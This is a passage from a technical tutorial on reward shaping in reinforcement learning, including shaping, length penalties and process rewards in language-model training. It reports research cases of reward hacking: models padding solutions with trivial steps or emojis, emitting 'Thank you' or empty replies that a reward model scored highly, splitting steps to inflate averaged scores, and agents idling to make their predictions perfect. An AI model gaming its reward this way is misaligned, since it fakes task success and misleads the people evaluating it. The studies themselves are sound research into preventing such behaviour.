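Stored experience can break the rule even then. Many algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose that the buffer holds the cart's moves from cell 2, with shaping rewards from the original potential. The designer then decides that cell 1 is worse than it looked and lowers its potential from −4 to −6. New experience in cell 1 uses the new number, so the value of that cell under shaping rises from 0.56 to 2.56. The stored move left from cell 2 still has its old reward of −1.6, and its value becomes

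−1.6 + 0.9 × 2.56 = 0.70

Moving right has a value of 0.29, so the cart now moves left. Lowering the potential of cell 1 has made that cell more attractive, because the agent receives the larger gain when it leaves but did not take the larger loss when it arrived.

The remedy is to store the states and recompute the shaping rewards whenever the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko did this in their experiments with learned potentials. However, the agent's value estimates still reflect the old potential and need time to adjust. In an earlier paper, they warn that these estimates may be too high or too low for the new potential to guide exploration well. Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning.

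Potentials can also depend on the action, so that the designer can recommend an action directly. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives the form as F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The agent then learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so it has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses an action. Suppose the designer recommends going right in cell 2 by giving right a potential of 2 and left a potential of 0. The learned values are −4.71 for right and −4.10 for left, so without the correction the agent will go left.

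A 2015 method converted any given reward into a changing, action-dependent potential. According to Forbes and colleagues, a later proof showed that the method preserves the best first action of a run, but that later actions may be wrong. The researchers who found this flaw proposed PIES as an alternative.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Exploration bonuses are hard to write as a potential because they depend on the agent's whole history. Forbes and colleagues developed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), which gives the agent its bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. If the cart gets a bonus of 1 on its first move and docks on its third, PBIM subtracts 1/0.9² = 1.23 on that third move, which has a discounted value of exactly 1. The bonuses then add nothing to any policy's return, but during the episode they can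 still guide a learner that looks only a short way ahead.

The amount that must be subtracted at the end of an episode grows quickly with the episode's length. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 23,000 at the end. One version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that positive and negative values partly cancel.

Generalized reward matching (GRM) can subtract a bonus earlier than PBIM does. It can subtract the bonus at any later time or in parts, as long as the whole amount, adjusted for discounting, is subtracted exactly once. In the version that Forbes and colleagues tested, this happens after D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a later subtraction of only 1.11. With D = 0, GRM subtracts every bonus immediately and shaping has no effect, while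 a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues also prove that every potential-based term is a case of GRM.

Both methods require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Otherwise an action could change a bonus the agent had already received, and the amounts would no longer cancel. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states usually meet this condition, but most bonuses for "empowerment", which reward an agent for having many options open, do not.

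### Correcting only the bonuses that mislead

A bonus does not have to be cancelled in full, because it does no harm as long as the best action stays best. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes a bonus only when it would otherwise change which action is best. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If the bonuses would make an inferior action look at least as good as the best one, ADOPS subtracts just enough to prevent that. If they would make one of the best actions look worse, ADOPS adds enough to make it one of the best again.

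With a bonus of 3 for each move right, the cart in cell 4 can dock immediately for a shaped return of −1 + 3 = 2. It can also step left, move back and then dock. This has a task return of −2.71, and the bonuses add 0.9 × 5.7 = 5.13, for a total of 2.42. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.42 from the reward for the step left, which makes docking immediately the best choice again. The same calculation gives a deduction of about 0.08 for moving left in cell 3 and none in cell 2. The cart keeps its bonuses for moving right, which PBIM or GRM would later subtract.

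| Method | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PIES | The agent finishes training on the task reward alone | Enough training and exploration after the weight reaches zero |
| Time-indexed potential | The optimal policies stay the same while the potential changes | Paired potentials, a potential of zero at the end of a run, and up-to-date rewards in any replay buffer |
| PBIM and GRM | The optimal policies stay the same while the agent receives bonuses | Episodes that end, full repayment, and bonuses that do not depend on later actions |
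| ADOPS | The optimal policies stay the same although total bonuses differ between actions | Correct optimal values for the task reward, and correct values for the bonuses |

The condition for ADOPS is the hardest to meet because it requires knowing the optimal values, and an agent that knew them would have nothing left to learn. In practice, ADOPS uses estimates from the networks it is training, so its early corrections may be wrong.

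Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which agents seldom score without an exploration bonus. ADOPS outperformed an agent that simply kept its bonus and had no guarantee, but PIES, PBIM and GRM did not. Forbes and colleagues conclude that the older methods don't suit long episodes with very rare rewards. PBIM's result may be partly due to the size of the amounts it subtracts to offset earlier bonuses. PIES has a different weakness in such a game, because it removes the bonus while the agent may still need it.

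## Shaping terms in the training of language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer against a known solution or a reward model trained on human judgements scores it. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, so designers have the same reasons to add shaping terms as in games with rare rewards.

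Many projects train with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.6, so correct answers are 0.4 above it and wrong ones 0.6 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.49, to get 0.82 and −1.22. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, without discounting, so training makes all the tokens of correct answers more likely and all those of wrong answers less likely.

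### Staying close to a reference model

The KL penalty subtracts β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] from the reward, where π is the model in training and ρ is the original model, usually called the reference model. This penalty kept GPT-2's English fluent after the sign error at OpenAI. Without it, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also note that, in practice, models trained on reward alone lose fluency and variety.

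With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the training reward gives an average of

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The second is 0 when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is optimal.

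Suppose there are only two answers. The better one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.1, and the other has a reward of 0.

| β | 0.1 × exp(1/β) | 0.9 × exp(0) | Final probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 2,203 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |

At β = 0.5, a perfectly trained model still gives the worse answer more than half the time. The designer accepts this to keep the model near the reference model, so the KL penalty is not a shaping term in the narrow sense.

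Only the ratio r/β matters. The formula also shows how much the penalty protects against a faulty reward model. If the reference model would give some absurd answer once in a million times, an extra reward of 13.8β makes that answer as likely as a normal one. At β = 0.1, a scoring error of 1.4 would be enough.

Scoring errors are less of a risk in projects that can check answers against known solutions, and some of these projects use a very small penalty or none. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty coefficient β to 0.001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets β to 0.

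### Charging for length

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers longer, and every token costs time and money. Designers therefore often subtract a cost per token.

Suppose a model can get 70% of questions right with 1,000 tokens each, or 80% with 5,000. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is k per 1,000 tokens, the average rewards are 0.7 − k and 0.8 − 5k, so the shorter, less accurate answers are optimal once k exceeds 0.025. They are the right choice if 4,000 tokens cost more than a tenth of what a correct answer is worth, in which case the cost of tokens belongs in J. But if the designer only wanted to stop the model from rambling, the penalty has changed the objective by accident.

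The penalty can also teach a model to give up, for the same reason the cart drove off the ledge. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 2% of the time if it uses 5,000 tokens. At k = 0.025 per 1,000 tokens, trying earns an average reward of 0.02 − 0.125 = −0.105, while stopping after 100 tokens with no answer earns −0.0025.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out a common formula that applies a length penalty only to correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 minus the penalty, and a wrong one earns 0. Trying the hard question now earns an average of 0.02 × 0.875 = 0.0175, which is more than giving up earns. The threshold in the first example rises only slightly, from 0.025 to 0.030. The paper warns that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance.

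Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, and *APR* (2026) describe several refinements.

| Scheme | How it treats length |
|---|---|
| RLOO-LP | A correct answer loses between 0 and α, depending on how its length compares with other correct answers to the same question |
| ALP | The cost per token is proportional to the share of the group's answers that are correct, with a minimum of one answer's share |
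| ShorterBetter | The target is the shortest correct answer in the group |
| A-DLP | The penalty weight depends on the gap in accuracy between the model and a reference model |

With ALP and a group of ten or more sampled answers, the penalty per token is nine times as large on a question the model gets right 90% of the time as on one it gets right 10% of the time. A-DLP resembles the Lagrangian methods for constraints because it adjusts its penalty weight based on measured performance.

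Nohara and colleagues trained three models, with between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, at many penalty strengths. Accuracy often peaked at a medium answer length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best 4-billion-parameter model with ALP scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the same model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. For one of the other models, training without a penalty did as well as training with the best penalty, or slightly better.

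Researchers sampled many answers to each question to find out why long answers did worse. As answers grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more questions, but individual answers varied more widely around it. A designer who plans to take a majority vote may therefore want a weaker length penalty than one who plans to use a single answer. The best penalty strength also varied between models and methods, so a value from one project is only a starting point for another.

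Where the penalty falls within an answer also matters. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut the average length from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 with only a marginal gain in accuracy. A fixed penalty per step gave the shortest answers but substantially lowered accuracy, especially on hard problems. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave 46.3% accuracy with 5,499 tokens, and adapting it to each step gave 46.5% with 4,367. Adapting the penalty therefore saved about a fifth of the tokens, with a negligible difference in accuracy.

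*StartLux-Decision* (October 2026) reports a less favourable trade-off for models that reason before deciding. It penalises reasoning only beyond a set budget. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning but reduced accuracy on pairs of test questions to 52.9%. Removing the penalty raised accuracy to 61.7% and lengthened the reasoning by 40%. Without the penalty, about a third of the model's attempts failed to finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with a tenth under a budget of 3,072.

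A prediction of length can also serve as a potential. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a network to predict the cost of the tokens still to come, and distinguishes between adding length to the objective and using the prediction only for shaping. If the prediction is used as a fixed potential that is 0 at the end of the answer, it adds the same total reward to every answer to a given prompt. It can provide earlier feedback about which choices lead to long answers, but it creates no lasting incentive to be brief, so a designer who wants shorter answers needs a length penalty in the objective.

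### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, typically by estimating whether the reasoning so far is correct. It provides feedback before the final answer, but summing its scores rewards the language model for writing more steps. If each step scores 0.9, three steps total 2.7 and ten total 9. Even with a bonus of 5 for a correct answer, a correct three-step solution receives 7.7, which is less than the reward for ten plausible steps that never reach the correct answer.

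In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a weight of 1 on the summed step scores and 5 on success. The model learned to write many short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 without solving anything. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. The researchers confirmed the cause by padding correct solutions by hand. Repeating a middle step or adding nonsense steps at the end raised the total reward.

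Clip and Delta are two changes to the reward that are meant to stop a model from gaining reward by padding its solution with extra steps. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at 0, so no step can receive a positive reward. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The last step's score counts as 0, and that step receives only the reward for success. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the Delta rewards are 0.5, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. The Delta rewards from any step before the last onward add up to that step's score, so adding more steps later doesn't increase the total.

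| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.44% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but adding step scores then improved results by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Delta doesn't fully preserve the objective either, because the total for a whole solution is the first step's score plus the reward for success, and the model chooses its first step. The model can gain at most 1 point from a misleading first step, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

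If each step's reward is the change in score, new minus old, the rewards also telescope, adding up to the final score minus the starting score. A model whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 receives 0.4 in total, whether it then stops or writes nine more steps at 0.9. To preserve the optimal policy exactly, the designer would also have to set the final potential to 0, which subtracts the last 0.9 and leaves a total of −0.5 for every solution that starts at 0.5.

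Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the lowest score, which extra steps cannot raise. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, optimizing the sum led to collapse by training step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. They report an average of 49.3 with the minimum, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for training on correct answers alone.

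Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from one contest with 40 problems, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions average between 45.3 and 46.0. Checked answers also kept training stable, which is stronger evidence in their favor. Without them, the model trained on the minimum began at step 270 to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all, and the process reward model gave these replies high scores.

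Averaging the step scores stops rewarding extra steps directly, but models can still raise their scores by changing how they divide a solution into steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models rewarded partly for their share of correct steps split simple operations into many tiny ones. One wrong step among three gives a score of 2/3, but splitting the two correct steps into eight raises it to 8/9. Under another version of the reward, models put the whole solution into a single step to score 1 out of 1.

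### Normalising within a group

As with other methods that evaluate complete runs, exact potential-based shaping does not help GRPO when the program scores whole answers. All answers in a group share the term −Φ(prompt), so subtracting the group's average removes it. Any term that changes the scores after this subtraction must favour some answers over others. Dividing by the standard deviation can then make a tiny preference very large.

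Suppose an agent earns 10 for success and the designer adds a shaping term worth at most 0.1. In a group of four attempts that all fail, the shaping totals are 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. Subtracting their mean of 0 and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.071 gives normalised scores of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Making the shaping term ten times smaller does not change these scores, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. In a group with two successes, two failures and no shaping, each success scores 1 and each failure scores −1, so the best attempt in the all-failure group is reinforced more strongly than a success in this one.

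*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a shaping reward on language-model agents of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy. These rewards telescope to at most 0.1 per run. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents stopped completing tasks and stayed where nothing unexpected happened, which made their predictions perfect.

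| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual normalisation, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Usual normalisation, prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| No division by the standard deviation, prediction reward | 51.6% |
| No division by the standard deviation, no prediction reward | 52.6% |

As expected from the arithmetic, cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. Most settings had only one run, but the gap between 1% and 50% is too large for that to matter. The last two rows give less support for shaping, since without the division the prediction reward did no harm but did not measurably help either.

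The training software also kept the rewards from telescoping. It pooled up to 200 steps from the four attempts and normalised each step's own reward, so it never used the total for a run. Wang adds that the 1999 theorem did not apply anyway, because the potential measured the accuracy of the agent's own predictions and so depended on the policy as well as the state.

Ge, Liang and Yin (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that under mild conditions dividing by the standard deviation speeds up convergence, because it adapts the size of each update to the prompt. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, the different ways of normalising were statistically indistinguishable. A designer who adds small terms to the reward can therefore try leaving out the division, or normalise each term separately before weighting it, as Girgis and colleagues did for driving.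 With separate normalisation, Wang's agents no longer collapsed, but they still did worse than agents without the prediction reward.

### Tool calls

Feng and colleagues used a difference in scores to teach models when a tool is worth calling. Their models answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. During training, the model must give a quick answer just before the tool call and another after it has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the model's reward for the call is the second score minus the first.

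| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 2 | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | −2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −2 |

The sum gives a reward of 0 for a call that corrects a mistake and 2 for one that has no effect. It also rewards a model for writing its answer early so that both quick answers repeat it. Replacing the difference with the sum lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 72.0% to 67.5%. The model trained with the sum improved fastest at first but ended below one trained with ordinary GRPO.

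This comparison shows that the difference is a better reward than the sum. It doesn't show how much the difference helps by itself, because the full method also changes which parts of an answer get credit for the final result.

The difference has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the score of the quick answer. But Feng and colleagues call the 1999 theorem a "soundness argument" for their reward, not a guarantee, because they apply the reward to whole attempts after normalising it within a group, and because the quick answer only approximates the value of the state. Inaccuracy alone would be harmless, but this potential comes from the model's own answers, so it changes as the model learns.

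The reward also leaves out parts of the telescoping sum. Full shaping would reward the change in Φ during the reasoning before the call and subtract the last potential at the end, but Feng and colleagues reward only the change in between. A model that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it with the tool gets 2, while one that was right from the start gets 0, although both finish with the same answer. They also switch this reward off when a call makes the answer worse, so only the reward for the final answer penalizes the mistake. Rewarding only improvements made the bicycle go in circles, but here the program makes one comparison per attempt, so the model can't collect the reward repeatedly.

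Normalisation adds a further distortion. If one of eight attempts has a difference of 2 and the rest have 0, the normalised scores are 2.65 and −0.38, so the other seven attempts get a negative score even if the model had the right answer without the tool. But Feng and colleagues normalise this reward separately and then multiply it by 0.15, so the weight still limits its influence. In Wang's runs, the weight was applied before normalisation, and the division cancelled it.

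### Formal proofs

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Each step is a command called a tactic. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the error onwards score −0.1. The training program subtracts the group's success rate from each score, without dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the result to the usual GRPO score at the tactic's first token.

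The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Before | Final result only | Final result and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The gains are small, and the standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Giving every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1 produced similar results on MiniF2F and slightly worse ones on ProofNet, so it isn't clear how much information about the error's location helped training.

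Kim and Yun explain their scores with an ideal potential, the probability that the model will complete the proof from its current point. This probability rises as the model adds correct tactics and drops to 0 at the first error. They work backwards from Φ = 0 at the end of a finished proof to find potentials whose differences match its scores, without estimating the probability itself. Such potentials can be found for any sequence of rewards, including the ones that made the bicycle go in circles, so finding them doesn't guarantee that the scores leave the optimal policy unchanged.

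The shaping theorem requires a single potential for each state, but these potentials depend on what happens later. For attempts to prove the same theorem, the potential at the start is −3 if the proof succeeds in three tactics, −5 if it succeeds in five, and 0.2 if the attempt fails on its third tactic. Kim and Yun therefore claim no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Adding up these scores would give a successful proof more reward for using more tactics, just as padded solutions earned more in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Yun avoid this by crediting each tactic only with its own score, and average proof length stayed stable during training. Their method solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F problems, while a version that added up later scores solved 57.5%.

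The scores don't measure whether a valid tactic makes progress. In one of their failed proofs, for a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model substituted particular numbers into the given equation nine times, then called a tactic that could not handle the kind of statement left to prove. Lean reported an error only for the last tactic. The substitutions were valid, so they got the milder penalty, although they had brought the proof no closer to completion.

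## Choosing reward terms and checking them against the original cost

Most rewards used in practice have no proof that they preserve the best policy. A designer picks plausible terms, trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the weights and trains again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

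### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied the effects in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of a run's 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

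They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 choices of these numbers, ten times each, and ranked the choices by the number of hunger-free steps over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward gave about 94,000 hunger-free steps out of a possible 400,000 at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

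Few designers would consider most of those 5,196 rewards, and the totals combine learning speed with the quality of the final policy. But the pattern was similar for 107 rewards written by practitioners, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25 across four learning algorithms. So comparing two algorithms is unfair if the designer tuned the reward with only one of them.

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 practitioners each had an hour to train the best agent they could. Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added shaping. For 53% of them, the best policy under the final reward failed to solve the task in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at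 least one of three standard algorithms.

Most participants scored each situation by how good it looked, without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks sensible. The agent collects 0.3 at most steps there, whereas eating leads sooner or later to a long walk while hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step.

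### Published rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues found similar problems in published work. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. All eight groups that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping terms, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of these 13 rewards came from the ten papers studied closely. None of those eight papers separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed whether the terms preserved the best policy.

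Knox and colleagues then compared an imaginary run in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could evaluate nine of the ten rewards on both runs, and seven of those gave the run with the crash a higher total.

A further test asks how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose that a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving with a success probability of p is worth as much as staying parked when

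10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, or p = 5/6

This reward therefore allows one crash for every five successful trips. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times that estimate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

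A realistic crash penalty might teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward program and revise it based on training results. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 simulated tasks. Nine were grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and four involved robots.

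The first drafts had two common faults. One was "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. With a program that gave 0.02 per forward step, the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The other was misunderstanding the environment's software, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. Rewards too weak to guide the agent were rarer.

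To repair these faults, Wang and colleagues trained an agent briefly on each draft and applied simple rules to the results. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. They then gave the language model the program, the results and any warnings, and let it revise the program up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

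| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The diagnosis may not have caused the large gains on the first two tasks, because the revision prompt also included a general list of faults to avoid. Revision with that list but no specific warnings still reached 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% when the prompt gave only the numerical results. In a stricter test, the first draft was also written with the list and a full description of the software. None of the six differences between first draft and revision, across three language models and two tasks, was statistically clear. Picking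 the better of two drafts and revising it twice worked about as well for the same amount of training.

The program also wrongly warned of reward hacking every time on the running and hopping tasks, because these tasks have no defined success and it recorded a success rate of zero. The language model responded by removing useful terms.

Wang and colleagues don't claim that the generated rewards always preserve the best policy, because the reward programs don't have to take the potential-based form. They may omit or misapply the discount factor, or penalise a lack of progress.

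### Recording the original cost

Whoever writes the reward, the program should record the original cost J separately in every run, and the designer should use J to choose between policies. But when Knox and colleagues closely studied eight driving papers that used shaping, they found that only three reported the return at all.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives some evidence that this helps. It tested 30 choices in automated reward design on nine simulated tasks, and only four clearly improved results. One was ranking candidate rewards by the agent's success at the task. Another was keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own training reward, so the training reward can still be a useful guide within a single run.

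Choosing the best of many policies also favours lucky ones. Suppose 20 policies each succeed half the time and the designer tests each in ten runs. The chance that at least one succeeds eight times or more is about two in three. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again in new runs.

An agent can score well on J even when the training reward and the task reward have different best policies. For example, with a bonus of 3 for each move right, a cart that looks only one move ahead still docks, although shuttling is the best policy under its training reward. An agent can also score badly when the two rewards have the same best policy, because it may not have finished learning.

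J itself may also be wrong. In the same 2026 benchmark, nine of 67 learned policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two people who rated the videos, who also wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

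### Comparing a few runs by hand

A designer can find some faults before training by writing down a few runs and computing their returns under both the task reward and the training reward. For the cart with a bonus of 3, docking has the highest return under the task reward, followed by shuttling and then falling, but shuttling has a higher return than docking under the training reward.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, and the score measures how often the reward agrees:

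(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P counts the pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q counts those on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y counts pairs that only the person ranks as equal. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The cart's three runs form three pairs. The training reward ranks two correctly and one incorrectly, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

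Potential-based shaping can change the score unless both runs in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. For example, docking costs 3.44 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 4, so the run from cell 4 has the higher return under the task reward. With minus the distance to the dock as the potential, the returns become 0.56 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 4, which reverses the order.

In one study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The rankings came from the task's own measure of success, so they were more consistent than a real expert's might be. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer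 had seen the score and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

These comparisons depend on which runs the designer thinks of. If the cart's designer compares only docking and falling, the score is a perfect 1. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers fit rewards to the situations they have in mind. It proposes that an agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and act cautiously in new situations. The situations that reveal a flawed reward don't always look difficult. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a reward that led a simulated car to crash.

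### Loops, removed terms and small models

When checking for loops, the designer should compare the discounted return from repeating a loop forever with the return from finishing. With a bonus of 3, the cart gets a discounted return of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 by stepping left from cell 4 and back. Repeating this forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.81) = 4.21, while docking immediately is worth 2.

A loop with a positive reward isn't always harmful, because finishing may earn even more. A search for loops also misses one-time detours that earn the agent extra reward. A real robot never returns to exactly the same state, so the designer can instead look for runs in which the training reward keeps rising while the robot makes no progress on the task.

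Knox and colleagues suggest a related test for odd behaviour in a trained agent. The designer edits a recorded run to remove the odd behaviour, changing as little else as possible, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

Removing one term at a time and retraining shows whether the agent still needs that term. But two terms can have the same effect. If the reward subtracts 5 when the cart falls and another 5 for the damage, either penalty alone keeps the cart off the ledge. Each therefore looks unnecessary when removed, even though the cart falls if both are gone. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, since the removed term may have defined part of the task or only helped the agent learn.

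Chance can also produce large differences. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule that detects stalled learning, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% over three runs. Removing the rule could not have caused the drop, because it needed more than 1,000 episodes of training before it could give a warning, and the trial runs had only 500.

A small model of the task allows a more conclusive test, because a computer can find the best policy exactly. One method, value iteration, repeats the update

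V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions, of the expected [r + γV(s′)]

until the values stop changing, and then picks the best action in each state. The designer solves the model once with the task reward and once with the training reward, then measures both policies by J. For the cart with a bonus of 3, the first solution moves right everywhere and the second turns back at cell 4. This separates a faulty reward from unfinished learning, and it is how Booth and colleagues identified the faulty rewards in their study.

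The small model must still contain the situations that cause trouble. If the corridor had only one cell between the ledge and the dock, the cart could not shuttle and the bonus would look harmless. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 83% of the rewards worked with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked with food and water in opposite corners.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

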